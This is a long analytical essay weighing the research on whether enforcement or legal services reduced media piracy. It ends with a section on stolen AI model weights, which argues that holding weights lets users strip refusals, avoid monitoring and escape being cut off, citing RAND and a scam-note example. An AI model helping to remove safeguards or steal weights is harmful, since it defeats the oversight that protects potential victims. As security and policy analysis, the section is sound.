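The evidence for this account is thin, since it comes mainly from one American study of file-sharers and two national laws. The account is still more convincing than the claim that action against users never works, which can't easily explain what happened in the first six months of Sweden's law.

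### What became of these schemes

France abolished the penalty of suspending internet access in July 2013 but kept fines. In January 2022 it merged the HADOPI agency with the broadcasting regulator to form Arcom, which took over the warnings. The American equivalent, the Copyright Alert System, began in 2013 as a private agreement between five large internet providers and the music and film industries. After six alerts, a customer might face a slower connection, but no automatic legal action. The system's backers ended it in 2017.

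Some countries have since acted against users again, particularly over live television. In 2025 Italian police fined more than 2,000 people for subscribing to pirate television services. Paying customers can be easier to trace than BitTorrent users because a pirate seller's records may include their names. In the United States, lawsuits against individuals never entirely stopped. The adult-film company Strike 3 Holdings has sued thousands of BitTorrent users. Like the record labels, it usually starts by suing an unnamed defendant linked to an IP address.

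## Legal action against pirate platforms, sites and internet providers

Suing a platform looks more efficient than suing its users because one ruling can cut off millions of people. The record labels tried this first, winning the case that closed Napster before they began suing file-sharers in 2003.

Napster's users could switch to other programs, including Kazaa and Grokster. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, the US Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that Sony wasn't liable for what people copied on its Betamax video recorders, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. File-sharing software has lawful uses too, but in 2005 the Court held Grokster's distributor liable because it had actively encouraged infringement, for example by marketing the program directly to Napster's users.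 Grokster closed that November. A similar program, LimeWire, kept running until a court shut it down in 2010, by which time BitTorrent was well established.

These cases didn't end file-sharing. It is hard to tell whether they slowed it, because there was no unaffected group to compare with. Later shutdowns affected some people, films or countries much more than others, so their effects are easier to measure.

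### Megaupload

US authorities shut down the file-hosting site Megaupload on 19 January 2012. It had accounted for about 4% of worldwide internet traffic, and within days its 25 petabytes of files were gone. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) studied the effect on legal sales by comparing countries where the site had been more and less popular. In December 2011, almost 17% of Spanish internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister streaming site, compared with less than 2% of Americans. If the shutdown turned pirates into customers, legal sales should have risen most in countries like Spain.

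Using data on digital sales and rentals from three major studios in 12 countries, Danaher and Smith estimated that revenue in the 18 weeks after the Megaupload shutdown was 6.5 to 8.5% higher than it would have been without it. The same countries showed no such pattern a year later, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the increase.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Most of the variation in Megaupload's popularity came from Spain, France, Belgium and Mexico, but the United States accounted for more than 60% of the studios' digital sales. The estimate therefore assumes that Megaupload's American users reacted much like its Spanish and French users.

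The gain was also small compared with the number of people who lost access. About 24 million people in the 12 countries had visited the sites in December. The shutdown added roughly 53,000 to 66,000 purchases and rentals a week, or one a week for every 360 to 450 former visitors. At average prices, these were worth $7 million to $9 million over the 18 weeks. The head of the Motion Picture Association of America had said that Megaupload cost US copyright owners more than half a billion dollars. His figure covered more companies and a longer period, but the gap is still very large.

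Closing a less famous site might achieve less, because the estimate for Megaupload's closure includes the effect of changes at rival sites. Several rivals feared that they would be next, and one, Fileserve, stopped letting people download anything they hadn't uploaded themselves.

Megaupload's shutdown had a more mixed effect on box office revenue. In *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) compared the takings of films that had been on Megaupload with those of films that hadn't, across 14 countries. Only films that opened in many cinemas gained. Niche films lost revenue, and the average effect was negative.

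The researchers think this happens because some pirates recommend films to people who then pay to see them. A blockbuster has an advertising budget and can do without these recommendations, but a small film may depend on them. This resembles Zhang's finding that dropping copy protection mainly helped less popular albums. The evidence for word of mouth is only suggestive, though. The comparison would also understate the benefit of the shutdown if people who could no longer pirate one film went to the cinema to see another that had never been on Megaupload.

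### Closing sites that only hold links

Megaupload stored the films themselves, but many pirate sites only organise links to films stored elsewhere. Closing one of these sites makes the films harder to find but doesn't remove them.

The German link site kino.to had 79% of its market when a raid closed it in June 2011. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) tracked the browsing of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK throughout that year. Relative to the other countries, German visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5%. Kino.to's former users cut their visits by about 27%, a substantial fall but much less than one would expect after the loss of such a dominant site, because most had moved to other pirate sites. The researchers found little sign that Germans made more use of cinema websites, licensed video services or Amazon's DVD pages.

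News coverage of the raid seems to have attracted some new pirates. People who had never used kino.to but read articles about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. Most of this increase came from readers of articles that named alternative sites or indicated that people who only streamed had nothing to fear. People who read about the closure may already have been unusually curious about piracy, so the articles may not have caused the whole increase. The finding still casts some doubt on the view that publicity helps enforcement, which the French and Swedish laws seemed to support.

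The raid also made the next one harder by splitting the market. Six months later, an old rival, a new site called kinoX.to and a group of 17 smaller sites each had about a third of it.

A site closure in Brazil had more encouraging results for rightsholders. In November 2015, police shut down MegafilmesHD, a Portuguese-language link site with about 60 million visits a month. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, tracked 2,557 Brazilian internet users for three months before and after the shutdown, comparing heavy users of the site with light users and people who had never visited it. The shutdown increased former users' visits to other link sites by 20% and their time there by 61%, but it also increased their visits to Netflix by 6% and their time there by 11%.

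Piracy probably fell overall, despite the move to other sites. The average person in the sample spent 84 minutes a month on MegafilmesHD and other link sites combined before the raid, and 50 minutes afterwards. These raw averages also reflect any other changes over those months, but they suggest that the remaining sites replaced only part of what people had been watching.

Students and unemployed people seem to have been less likely to turn to Netflix, which would fit the idea that some pirates can't afford the legal price. This evidence is weak because students made up only 8% of the sample and unemployed people 10%, and the difference for students was small enough that it could well be due to chance. Danaher and colleagues also tested many characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of their other results are probably due to chance too. They suggest that cheaper or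 ad-supported subscriptions could help legal services win over people who lose access to a pirate site.

### Blocking one site or many

Blocking a foreign site, unlike shutting it down, doesn't require help from the country where it operates. This is one reason why more than 40 countries have used blocking, according to the research review by Danaher and colleagues. Internet providers typically block a site by no longer translating its name into the numerical address that a browser needs. Users can get round this by going to another pirate site, finding a copy of the blocked one under a new name, or using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

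The best evidence comes from the UK, where the High Court ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 video piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) uses a tracking company's records to compare people who had often visited the blocked sites with those who had rarely or never done so. Each set of blocks cut visits to the targeted sites by roughly 80 to 90%, but the other effects differed between the sets.

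| Sites blocked | Other pirate sites | VPN use | Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Torrent visits rose | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | File-host visits fell, torrent visits did not | Rose | +8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Visits fell | No clear change | +7 to 12% |

The result for The Pirate Bay matches that of a study by Poort, Leenheer and others, which found that blocking the site in the Netherlands had no lasting effect on total piracy.

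The gains in 2013 and 2014 are less certain than they appear in the table. For 2013, the tracking company supplied only averages for ten groups of users. In the researchers' most cautious test, an increase this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. Earlier versions of the paper reported a larger increase for 2013, at 12% in a summary by Smith and 11% in a draft by Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018).

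The 2014 data covered 24,620 people, but a few very heavy pirates may account for much of the result. Average monthly visits to paid streaming sites rose by 0.7 among people who had hardly used the blocked sites, by 0.3 to 0.8 among light and moderate users, and by 2.2 among the 122 people who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month. It is also doubtful that the blocks reduced visits to other pirate sites, because those visits were already falling beforehand and the 2018 draft found no such effect.

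The practical gain was modest too. An increase of 7 to 12% meant one extra visit to a paid service every four to six months for each affected person. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the 2014 blocks brought in 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers. That is about 2 to 3% of Netflix's UK growth over the following year, and would be worth £300,000 to £420,000 a month at £6.99 per subscriber. These figures exclude people who would otherwise have cancelled a subscription and people who bought or rented single films. The researchers followed users for only three months after each set of blocks, so they can't say whether people later returned to piracy through new sites.

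### Why breadth matters, and what else might

In the cost model, someone who loses a favourite site has to learn to use a new one, unless they already know another. Suppose there are 20 equally popular pirate sites, and each viewer knows how to use three of them. Blocking one site leaves everyone with at least two they know. Blocking 10 leaves about 11% of viewers with none, blocking 15 leaves 40%, and blocking 19 leaves 85%. The first few blocks therefore have almost no effect, while later ones have much more. Viewers with no familiar site left must search for a new one, which may be unreliable or carry malicious software, so they may decide that Netflix is less trouble.

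Blocks could also reduce piracy by making people think the authorities are getting serious. Danaher and colleagues consider this less likely, because fear should have reduced all kinds of piracy in 2013, but visits fell at file-hosting sites and not at torrent sites. Several of the blocked sites linked to films on file hosts, so blocking them would make those films harder to find without affecting torrents. This inference is sensible, but it rests on ten groups of users, and the heaviest pirates' visits to torrent sites were already rising before the blocks.

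The British cases differed in the availability of well-known legal services as well as in the number of sites. Netflix had been in the UK for only four months when the Pirate Bay block began, but by late 2013 it was well known. The same pattern appears in Germany and Brazil. The kino.to raid came three years before Netflix reached Germany, and it produced no visible gain in legal consumption. MegafilmesHD was also a single link site, but when it closed, Brazilians could turn to Netflix, which already had more than 70% of the country's subscription streaming market.

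Danaher and colleagues explain the contrast between Germany and Brazil differently, by how widely each site was used. Only 17% of people in the German study had used kino.to, while 40% of the Brazilian sample had used MegafilmesHD. Both explanations may be right, and there are too few cases to separate them. But Aguiar and colleagues also suspect that better and cheaper legal services would have led more Germans to switch. If so, enforcement creates paying customers mainly where a good legal service already exists. This would fit the cost model, which predicts that enforcement converts pirates who are already close to switching.

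A 2024 working paper by Danaher, Sivan, Smith and Telang also found that more recent blocks in India and Brazil increased legal consumption, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

Most of the favourable evidence on shutdowns and blocking comes from this overlapping group of researchers, whose centre receives gifts from the film industry. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees his right to publish results regardless of what the studios think of them. The group did publish its finding that blocking The Pirate Bay did not benefit legal services, which supports his claim. However, Peukert and Claussen, who worked on both the kino.to study and the cinema study, reached less favourable conclusions about enforcement. A replication of the British results by an unconnected team would be valuable.

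### Takedown notices

A rightsholder can also seek the removal of individual files. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, protects online services that store users' material from liability for their users' infringement if they meet certain conditions, including removing infringing material when a rightsholder notifies them.

Reimers (2016) studied a company that searched for pirated e-books, got websites to remove them and had search engines drop the links. Sales of the protected titles rose by about 14 to 15%. The year-long field experiment with books had a less encouraging result. Its titles were chosen at random, which makes its comparison cleaner, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain of the size Reimers found.

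Takedown notices work less well when pirates can put a file back as quickly as the rightsholder can get it removed. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) exam
ines 1,057 channels sharing pirated films and television on the messaging service Telegram. The researchers argue that pressure on websites has driven pirates to platforms like Telegram. It stores files of up to 2 GB, so an operator doesn't need a separate file host that might disappear as Megaupload did. Many channels only direct users to other channels or automated accounts that supply the film, and some advertise a backup channel in case the first goes down.

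These channels can be taken down. Of 642 posts that pointed to another channel, 184 had links that no longer worked. The researchers also built a tool that finds and reports new piracy channels, which led to the removal of 524 channels in 61 days. They didn't measure whether the users of those channels watched less pirated content afterwards.

Gyawali and colleagues estimate that rightsholders lost at least $17.49 billion from 4.85 billion views, or about $3.60 a view. That figure is probably far too high, because it is close to the price of a legal rental.

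### The Supreme Court's ruling for internet providers

Rightsholders have also tried to make internet providers act against their customers. In 2018 a group of music companies sued Cox, a large American provider, for continuing to serve people it knew were repeat infringers. A monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of alleged infringement, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

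On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended that infringement. Rightsholders can show intent only by proving that the provider encouraged infringement, as Grokster had, or tailored its service to it. Knowing that some customers are pirates and continuing to serve them isn't enough.

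Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox wasn't liable but thought the majority had narrowed the law too far. They warned that providers now have little reason to comply with the 1998 Act, which protects them from liability only if they have a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. This affects warning schemes as well as lawsuits, because the threat of liability was one of the few ways rightsholders could make providers pass on warnings. Congress could restore that threat by changing the law.

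Congress could also authorise site blocking. It abandoned an earlier attempt, the Stop Online Piracy Act, in January 2012 after large protests by internet companies and users. In 2025, Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act and a group of senators introduced the Block BEARD Act. As introduced, both bills would let rightsholders ask a federal court to order American providers to block foreign piracy sites.

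### Live sport and the blocking of lawful sites

Blocking a pirated stream of a football match is useless once the match has finished, so Italy and Spain have adopted much faster systems. Under a 2023 Italian law, internet providers must block a reported source of pirated live sport within 30 minutes. Rightsholders submit the domain names and IP addresses of these sources through Piracy Shield, a platform that the communications regulator launched in February 2024. In Spain, the football league LaLiga uses a December 2024 court order to have providers block IP addresses during matches.

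Fast blocking leaves little time to check for mistakes. In October 2024, Piracy Shield blocked part of Google Drive, so many Italians couldn't download their own files for several hours. Blocking a numerical address instead of a site name can also cut off lawful sites, because companies such as Cloudflare put many unrelated websites behind the same address. Since February 2025, Spanish providers have repeatedly blocked Cloudflare addresses on match days, which has made lawful websites unreachable, including those of small businesses.

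The British estimates are a poor guide to whether blocking sports streams is worthwhile. The High Court's orders named particular film and television sites, and the study measured only the benefits to legal services, not the costs of blocking. A fan who loses a stream may subscribe, look for another stream or miss the match, and a sports subscription costs much more than Netflix did in 2014. A fair test would compare new subscriptions on days with and without blocking, and weigh the extra revenue against the business that lawful sites lost.

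## Surveys, long-run trends and the case that markets did more than enforcement

Studies of particular measures mostly cover weeks or months, but the claim that streaming beat piracy concerns two decades. Surveys and website traffic data cover longer periods but are much worse at separating causes. Quintais and Poort, of the University of Amsterdam, used surveys to argue that markets, not enforcement, had reduced piracy.

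Their data come from the 13-country survey that Poort and colleagues used to estimate displacement. It had 34,673 respondents in 2017, about 2,700 in each country. A similar survey had covered six of the countries in 2014, so the researchers could measure how piracy had changed. The first four columns below show percentages of internet users in the previous year, and the last two are calculated from them.

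| | Pirated something, 2014 | Pirated something, 2017 | Used a legal source, 2014 | Used a legal source, 2017 | Pirates per 100 legal users, 2014 | Pirates per 100 legal users, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 45% | 40% | 68% | 61% | 66 | 66 |
| Germany | 28% | 29% | 82% | 81% | 34 | 36 |
| Poland | 69% | 52% | 84% | 70% | 82 | 74 |
| Spain | 71% | 64% | 84% | 81% | 85 | 79 |
| Sweden | 47% | 38% | 78% | 79% | 60 | 48 |
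| United Kingdom | 38% | 36% | 84% | 79% | 45 | 46 |

The share of people who pirated fell everywhere except Germany. But the share who used legal sources also fell everywhere except Sweden, mainly because fewer people bought discs. In France and the UK, the number of pirates for every 100 legal users hardly changed. This doesn't look like a simple move from pirate sites to legal services, although total legal spending rose in most of the countries.

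The piracy figures also leave out stream-ripping. Quintais and Poort cite a British study that found stream-ripping increased 141% between January 2014 and September 2016, so some people who seemed to give up piracy may have switched to ripping.

In most of the European countries, piracy per head rose for most media even though fewer people pirated. Suppose 45 people in every 100 pirate 20 items each, for a total of 900. If five of them stop and the other 40 pirate 25 items each, the total rises to 1,000. Casual pirates may have found legal services good enough, while the people who pirated most carried on. Nearly all pirates also used legal sources.

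### How Quintais and Poort reach their conclusion

Quintais and Poort first asked legal experts in each country what rightsholders could do about piracy. The experts reported that nearly every kind of piracy in the study was illegal or made an internet company liable, and that rightsholders could use blocking orders, takedown notices, fines and criminal charges. They were often unsure how well these measures worked. Quintais and Poort infer that a shortage of legal powers is not the problem.

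They then show that piracy is closely related to income. In 2017, 84% of internet users in Indonesia, 73% in Thailand and 67% in Brazil had pirated something, compared with 23% in Japan. The law explains these differences less well. Downloading music from illegal sources was against the law in both Spain and Japan, but 35% of Spain's population pirated music, compared with 9% of Japan's. Spain had more pirates per legal user than its income would predict, even though it had many enforcement measures and kept adding more.

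This is decent evidence that passing more laws doesn't guarantee less piracy, but weak evidence that enforcement doesn't work. All 13 countries had substantial enforcement powers, so comparing them can't show what would happen without any. Spain may also have adopted so many measures because it had so much piracy.

Poorer countries tend to have fewer legal services as well as less money, so comparing countries can't separate the two causes. Quintais and Poort note that some major platforms weren't available in Thailand or Indonesia. Income is also a doubtful explanation for changes over time, because three years is a short time for incomes to change enough to produce a fall in piracy like Poland's, from 69% to 52%.

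The better evidence for their view comes from an earlier study of the Netherlands by Poort and Weda. Between 2008 and 2012, Dutch music piracy fell while piracy of films and television almost doubled. Spotify arrived in 2010, but Netflix had not yet launched there by the end of the period. The country, its copyright law and people's incomes were the same for both kinds of piracy, so they can't easily explain the difference. Faster internet connections might, since they made films much easier to download but made less difference to songs.

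TorrentFreak's *Legal Options Are a Better Way to Beat Piracy Than Enforcement* points out that the article contains no data showing that better legal services caused the fall between 2014 and 2017. Poort agreed that the lack of direct evidence was a weak point. The site cited Sweden, which had the sharpest fall in pirates per legal user but no obvious improvement in legal services relative to other countries.

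Sweden doesn't fit the enforcement explanation well either. Its courts first ordered internet providers to block pirate sites in 2017, too late to explain most of the fall in piracy. British courts had granted more than 500 injunctions against service providers by 2015, but the share of British internet users who pirated fell by only two percentage points.

### The case that both remedies are needed

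Danaher and colleagues reviewed much the same literature in 2020 and concluded that both remedies work, that neither eliminates piracy, and that they probably reinforce each other. They reason that people will switch more readily when pirated copies are hard to find and legal ones are easy to get, but acknowledge that they know of no research establishing that the remedies reinforce each other. The cost model predicts this effect for some viewers, and Brazilians' move to Netflix after the MegafilmesHD shutdown is consistent with it, but nobody has randomly varied both remedies to test whether their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

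Both camps accept that better legal access reduces piracy, and they disagree mainly about whether enforcement adds much. In his 2022 review, Poort acknowledged that enforcement measures have some effects but called them "limited and often temporary". That fairly describes Sweden's 2009 law, but not the French law, whose effect lasted at least two years.

The evidence also does not show which remedy is stronger, because studies of legal access mostly measure how much piracy fell, while many enforcement studies measure how much legal sales rose. A 12% fall in piracy, for example, is not comparable to an 8% rise in visits to paid services.

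Both camps have funders with an interest in the answer. Google, which owns YouTube and receives requests from rightsholders to remove pirate links from its search results, paid for the Amsterdam research. It stands to gain if governments rely on better legal services instead of imposing more duties on internet companies. The US Patent and Trademark Office commissioned the 2020 review, and the Carnegie Mellon research centre that produced much of the work the review covers receives gifts from the film industry.

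The funding doesn't make either group's data wrong, but each group is more confident in its policy advice than in its evidence. Quintais and Poort call repressive measures misguided, though they mainly found that the measures' effectiveness is uncertain. Smith, who co-wrote the 2020 review, later told lawmakers in a policy memo for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that they can "confidently use government regulation to reverse these harms." He describes the early rise in Swedish music sales but not how it faded, and reports that blockbusters gained from Megaupload's closure without discussing the losses of niche films.

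### What has happened since

MUSO counted 14.2% fewer visits to pirate sites worldwide in 2025 than in 2024, the steepest annual fall since 2020. Visits had fallen 5.7% in 2024, according to MUSO's *What 216 Billion Visits to Piracy Sites Reveal About Global Media*.

| | Visits in 2024 (billions) | Visits in 2025 (billions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 96.8 | 83.4 | −13.8% |
| Publishing | 66.4 | 65.8 | −0.9% |
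| Film | 24.3 | 16.8 | −30.9% |
| Software, including games | 14.9 | 11.2 | −24.5% |
| Music | 14.0 | 8.4 | −40.3% |

MUSO sells anti-piracy services and audience data to rightsholders. Its report describes piracy as a sign of unmet demand and also calls blocking essential, and both messages are useful to that business. Its explanations therefore deserve more caution than its counts. For example, MUSO credits mature streaming services for the fall in music piracy, but those services were already mature in 2024, so they don't easily explain a 40% fall in one year. Some large stream-ripping sites may have closed or moved, or listeners may have switched to apps that MUSO doesn't count.

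The EU's figures also show a large fall, but most of it happened earlier. In 2023 the average internet user made about 6.5 visits a month to pirate sites for film, music and television, half as many as in 2017, according to Bornas Cayuela. Some of this drop came from growth in the number of regular internet users in the EU, from 262 million to 300 million, and newcomers may pirate less than people who were already online. Total visits still fell by about 43%.

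The decline wasn't steady. Overall piracy in the EU rose during 2021 and then levelled off. In Ireland, visits to pirate sites peaked as late as 2023, at 554 million, according to MUSO figures reported by the broadcaster RTÉ. EUIPO also gets its data from MUSO, so its figures don't independently confirm MUSO's.

Surveys provide a separate check, but their estimates of how many people pirate vary widely. In EUIPO's 2023 survey, only 14% of Europeans admitted to using illegal sources, as Bornas Cayuela notes, while the Amsterdam survey's figures for EU countries ranged from 29% to 64% of internet users. The surveys covered different countries and years, but their wording probably matters too, because people may not think of a particular site as illegal until they read a description of it in a survey. So changes within one survey are more informative than comparisons between surveys.

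TorrentFreak's *UK Live Sports Piracy Sets New Record* reports that the share of people in the UK government's tracking survey who had used any illegal source fell from 32% in 2022 to 29% in 2024. In Italy, a survey for the audiovisual industry's anti-piracy federation found that 37% of people pirated in 2025, down 4% from 2024 and 7% from 2023. Pekic reports that 60% of Italians now think pirates are likely to be caught, and that the authorities blocked more than 100,000 sites in a year. These figures are consistent with visible enforcement deterring people, but piracy was also falling in many countries without such a system, so we can't credit the blocking for Italy's modest decline without a comparison group.

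Surveys of why people pirate tend to support both sides of the argument about price and service. The Intellectual Property Office's *Online behaviours* (2016) found that British pirates first mentioned that pirated content was free, then that it was quick, easy and convenient. Conscience seems to matter less. In the 2026 survey behind Brazzill and colleagues' report for an anti-piracy campaign, 42% of illegal streamers said they knew it was wrong, and more than half of those expected to carry on.

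### Television, comics and live sport

Television fits poorly with the view that more legal services mean less piracy. The number of video platforms in the EU almost quadrupled between 2018 and 2020 and doubled again by 2023, yet television piracy edged up after 2021. Exclusive series may explain why the extra platforms didn't help more. The number of music platforms grew by only 32% between 2020 and 2023, but a listener needed just one.

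Bornas Cayuela nevertheless found less television piracy where more legal channels were available, and less film piracy where more people knew about legal offers. The models account for income, inequality and the number of young people, among other things. But a count of channels doesn't measure whether viewers can afford them or find the series they want on them, and people who use legal services will know more about them. The findings support the market explanation but don't measure how large the effect is.

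Publishing is the second-largest category of piracy, and manga, or Japanese comics, made up 73% of its visits in 2025. Anime, or Japanese animation, accounts for a quarter of television piracy. Fans translate new manga chapters and post them before official versions appear, and many countries have few affordable licensed editions. This is close to Newell's original complaint about late releases and missing translations. But MUSO also ranks Japan third for visits to publishing piracy sites, and translation can't be the reason Japanese readers use them.

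Richer countries have more piracy of live sport, whereas in most of EUIPO's other models either higher income or greater equality goes with less piracy. Bornas Cayuela suggests that sports subscriptions may cost more in richer countries, and that people who already pay for music and films may not want another subscription. The Amsterdam survey didn't cover sport, so its conclusions about income may not apply there.

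Live sport's share of television piracy visits rose from 10.3% in 2024 to 11.6% in 2025, and MUSO describes it as the fastest-growing part of television piracy. But total television visits fell so much that sports visits probably fell slightly too, from about 9.9 billion to 9.7 billion. In the UK, however, piracy of live sport reached a record in the 2024 tracking survey. *Illegal Sports Streaming in UK Soared 33% in First Half of 2025* (Solon, 2026) cites a report by the analytics firm Yield Sec that the ten largest pirate sports sites attracted 1.6 billion views in those six months. Unlicensed gambling companies provide most of the sites' advertising.

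These counts also miss pirate IPTV, subscription services that deliver hundreds or thousands of channels through an app or a box connected to the television. EUIPO has data only on visits to sites where people sign up. In a simulation with cautious assumptions, 1% of EU internet users subscribed during 2022 and 2023. An industry alliance had estimated that 4.5% of the EU population used such services in 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *EU Research Links Youth Unemployment and Income Inequality to More Piracy*. The 1% figure leaves out anyone who subscribed before 2022, so the true share could be well above it.

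Subscribers to pirate IPTV services are willing to pay for television, but they want nearly every channel in one place at a low price, which legal companies rarely offer. If viewers have moved from pirate websites to these services, piracy has fallen less than the drop in website visits suggests.

### How could music piracy fall so far?

In the studies of individual titles, legal access reduced piracy by 25% at most. Yet EU visits to music piracy sites fell by 32% between 2017 and 2018, and MUSO's worldwide count fell by 40% in 2025. If legal access has such modest effects, streaming seems unlikely to have caused declines this large.

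Part of the answer is that the studies compare titles that joined a service with titles that didn't, so they miss any reduction in piracy that affects both groups. Suppose a studio adds its films to a service and some pirates like the service enough to stop using torrents. Weekly downloads of the studio's films fall from 100 to 60, and downloads of other films fall from 100 to 75. If nothing else has changed, adding the films has reduced piracy of them by 40%, but the comparison shows only the difference between the two groups, 15 percentage points.

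A whole catalogue can also attract people who wouldn't subscribe for a single title. If 15 of every 100 pirates already subscribe to a service, adding one film gives only those 15 a way to watch it at no extra cost, and few of the other 85 will subscribe for it. But if the service adds nearly everything, 60 might subscribe, and the possible reduction in piracy is four times as large. Music services came to offer nearly everything, while video services moved further from doing so as studios withdrew their titles to start their own services.

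The household trial by Godinho de Matos and colleagues comes closest to testing the case for markets. Extrapolating its results suggests that even a perfect catalogue would reduce piracy by only about a quarter, much less than the long-run decline in music piracy. However, the trial was short and covered only households that already pirated.

Small effects can add up over several years. If one pirate in ten gives up each year and nobody replaces them, fewer than half remain after seven years. Some habits do seem strong, since 57% of visits to pirate sites in 2025 came from people who went directly to a site without using a search engine or a link. Many of them will never see a legal alternative promoted in search results, so they may take years to switch. But slow changes in habit should produce a fairly smooth decline, whereas MUSO's count of music piracy fell sharply until 2020, partly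 recovered by 2023 and then fell again.

A new generation could speed up the decline in piracy, because people who grew up with Spotify never had to learn to use torrents. Over seven years, younger people replace most of the 15-to-24 age group. The evidence is mixed. Piracy among Italians aged 10 to 14 is at its lowest recorded level, but at 37% it matches the rate for the whole population. EUIPO finds more music piracy in countries with more young people, and IFPI's surveys found that young listeners were especially likely to rip streams. Today's teenagers may still pirate less music than their predecessors did.

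Phones probably helped legal music more than legal video, since subscribers could listen anywhere without copying files. But stream-ripping sites also work on phones, which are now the main way people in the EU reach pirated music. For all media, mobile devices account for 52% of visits to pirate sites. Phones have changed how people pirate, but it is unclear how much they have reduced piracy.

Rising incomes are a weaker explanation for the fall in music piracy. They should have reduced film and television piracy too, but in the Netherlands it almost doubled while music piracy fell. EUIPO's results are also confusing, because lower music piracy is associated with both more equal incomes and higher youth unemployment. Income better explains why piracy is so common in Indonesia than why it fell in Europe.

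Enforcement is harder to rule out because it was present throughout. Courts had closed Napster, Grokster and LimeWire, and people who still pirated faced some risk and inconvenience. As the cost model suggests, that may have made streaming more effective at reducing piracy, even if enforcement caused no visible drop by itself. Comparing music with film can't test this, because the same laws protected both.

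The most convincing explanation for the unusual decline in music piracy is still that legal services offered a complete catalogue, with a free version for people who wouldn't pay, and that people had enough years to change their habits. This fits the Dutch contrast and the persistence of television piracy, and the small effects in the single-title studies don't contradict it. But it is inferred from several imperfect comparisons, and we can't tell from it how far music piracy would have fallen if pirating had carried no risk.

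## Stolen AI model weights: is the demand for a low price or for control?

Legal access seems to have reduced piracy most in music, where a subscription came to offer nearly everything that a pirated file did. Applied to AI models, the same reasoning goes like this:

1. People want fewer illicit copies when a legal substitute gives them the same thing.
2. An API or an open-weight model gives them the same thing as stolen weights.
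3. So cheap APIs and good open-weight models reduce the demand for stolen weights.

The film and television studies support the first premise, although most found that piracy of a title was only 10 to 20% lower when a popular service carried it. The second premise is much more doubtful. It holds for someone who wants cheap answers from a good model, but not for someone who wants to use the model in ways its developer would prevent.

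### What possession adds

A song sounds much the same on Spotify as it does from a pirated file, but a model behind an API is a different product from the same model on someone's own computers, because the API provider can refuse requests, record them and close the customer's account.

| | API | Open-weight model | Stolen frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best models on sale | Usually some months behind | As good as the model stolen |
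| Refusals | The provider sets them | The user can remove them | The user can remove them |
| Records of use | The provider can keep them | None, if the user runs it privately | None, if the user runs it privately |
| Cut-off | The provider can ban the user | Nobody can stop the user | Nobody can stop the user |
| Modification | Within the provider's limits | Free | Free |
| Insight into how the developer built its best model | Little | Little | Some |

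*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that someone with a model's weights needs only hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into) to use it without restrictions or monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable models, and would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

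In a 2023 letter to Meta, two US senators gave a small example of the difference between using a model through an API and having its weights (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They wrote that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while LLaMA, a Meta model that people could download, wrote it. The senators asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead, which assumes that an API gives people less than the weights do.

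People with good intentions can want this control too. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model-hosting company Hugging Face suffered a break-in in July 2026 and analysed it largely with its own AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the team first tried models from the AI company Anthropic, but these refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. The team then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which solved a problem that a cheaper API would not have solved.

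The cost model, in which the most someone will pay for legal access is (c − m)L, can represent both demand for a low price and demand for control. As an invented example, suppose someone has 100 tasks a month (L), and each would cost $2 in hardware and risk to do on stolen weights (c). If the API's limits cost them $0.50 a task (m), they will pay up to $150 a month for the API. If the API refuses every task and each is worth $20 to them, m is $20 and the formula gives −$1,800, which means they would not switch to the API even if it were free.

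Stolen weights also save an ordinary user less money than a pirated film does. Playing a pirated film costs almost nothing, but every answer from a model takes computing power. RAND cites an estimate of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that rate, generating 90,000 words, about the length of a novel, would cost up to 60 cents. A thief would avoid only the provider's markup and would still have to pay for the computing, probably at a higher rate, because a large provider can spread the cost of its hardware over many customers.

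Theft saves far more money for someone who would otherwise train a similar model. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A cheap API does not remove this financial motive, because renting a model does not replace owning one for someone who wants to build a business or a weapons programme on it.

### Who would want stolen weights

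RAND interviewed 32 experts and used their judgments to estimate which types of attack would be feasible for five categories of attacker. The categories range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a similar range, from amateur hackers to states, and notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

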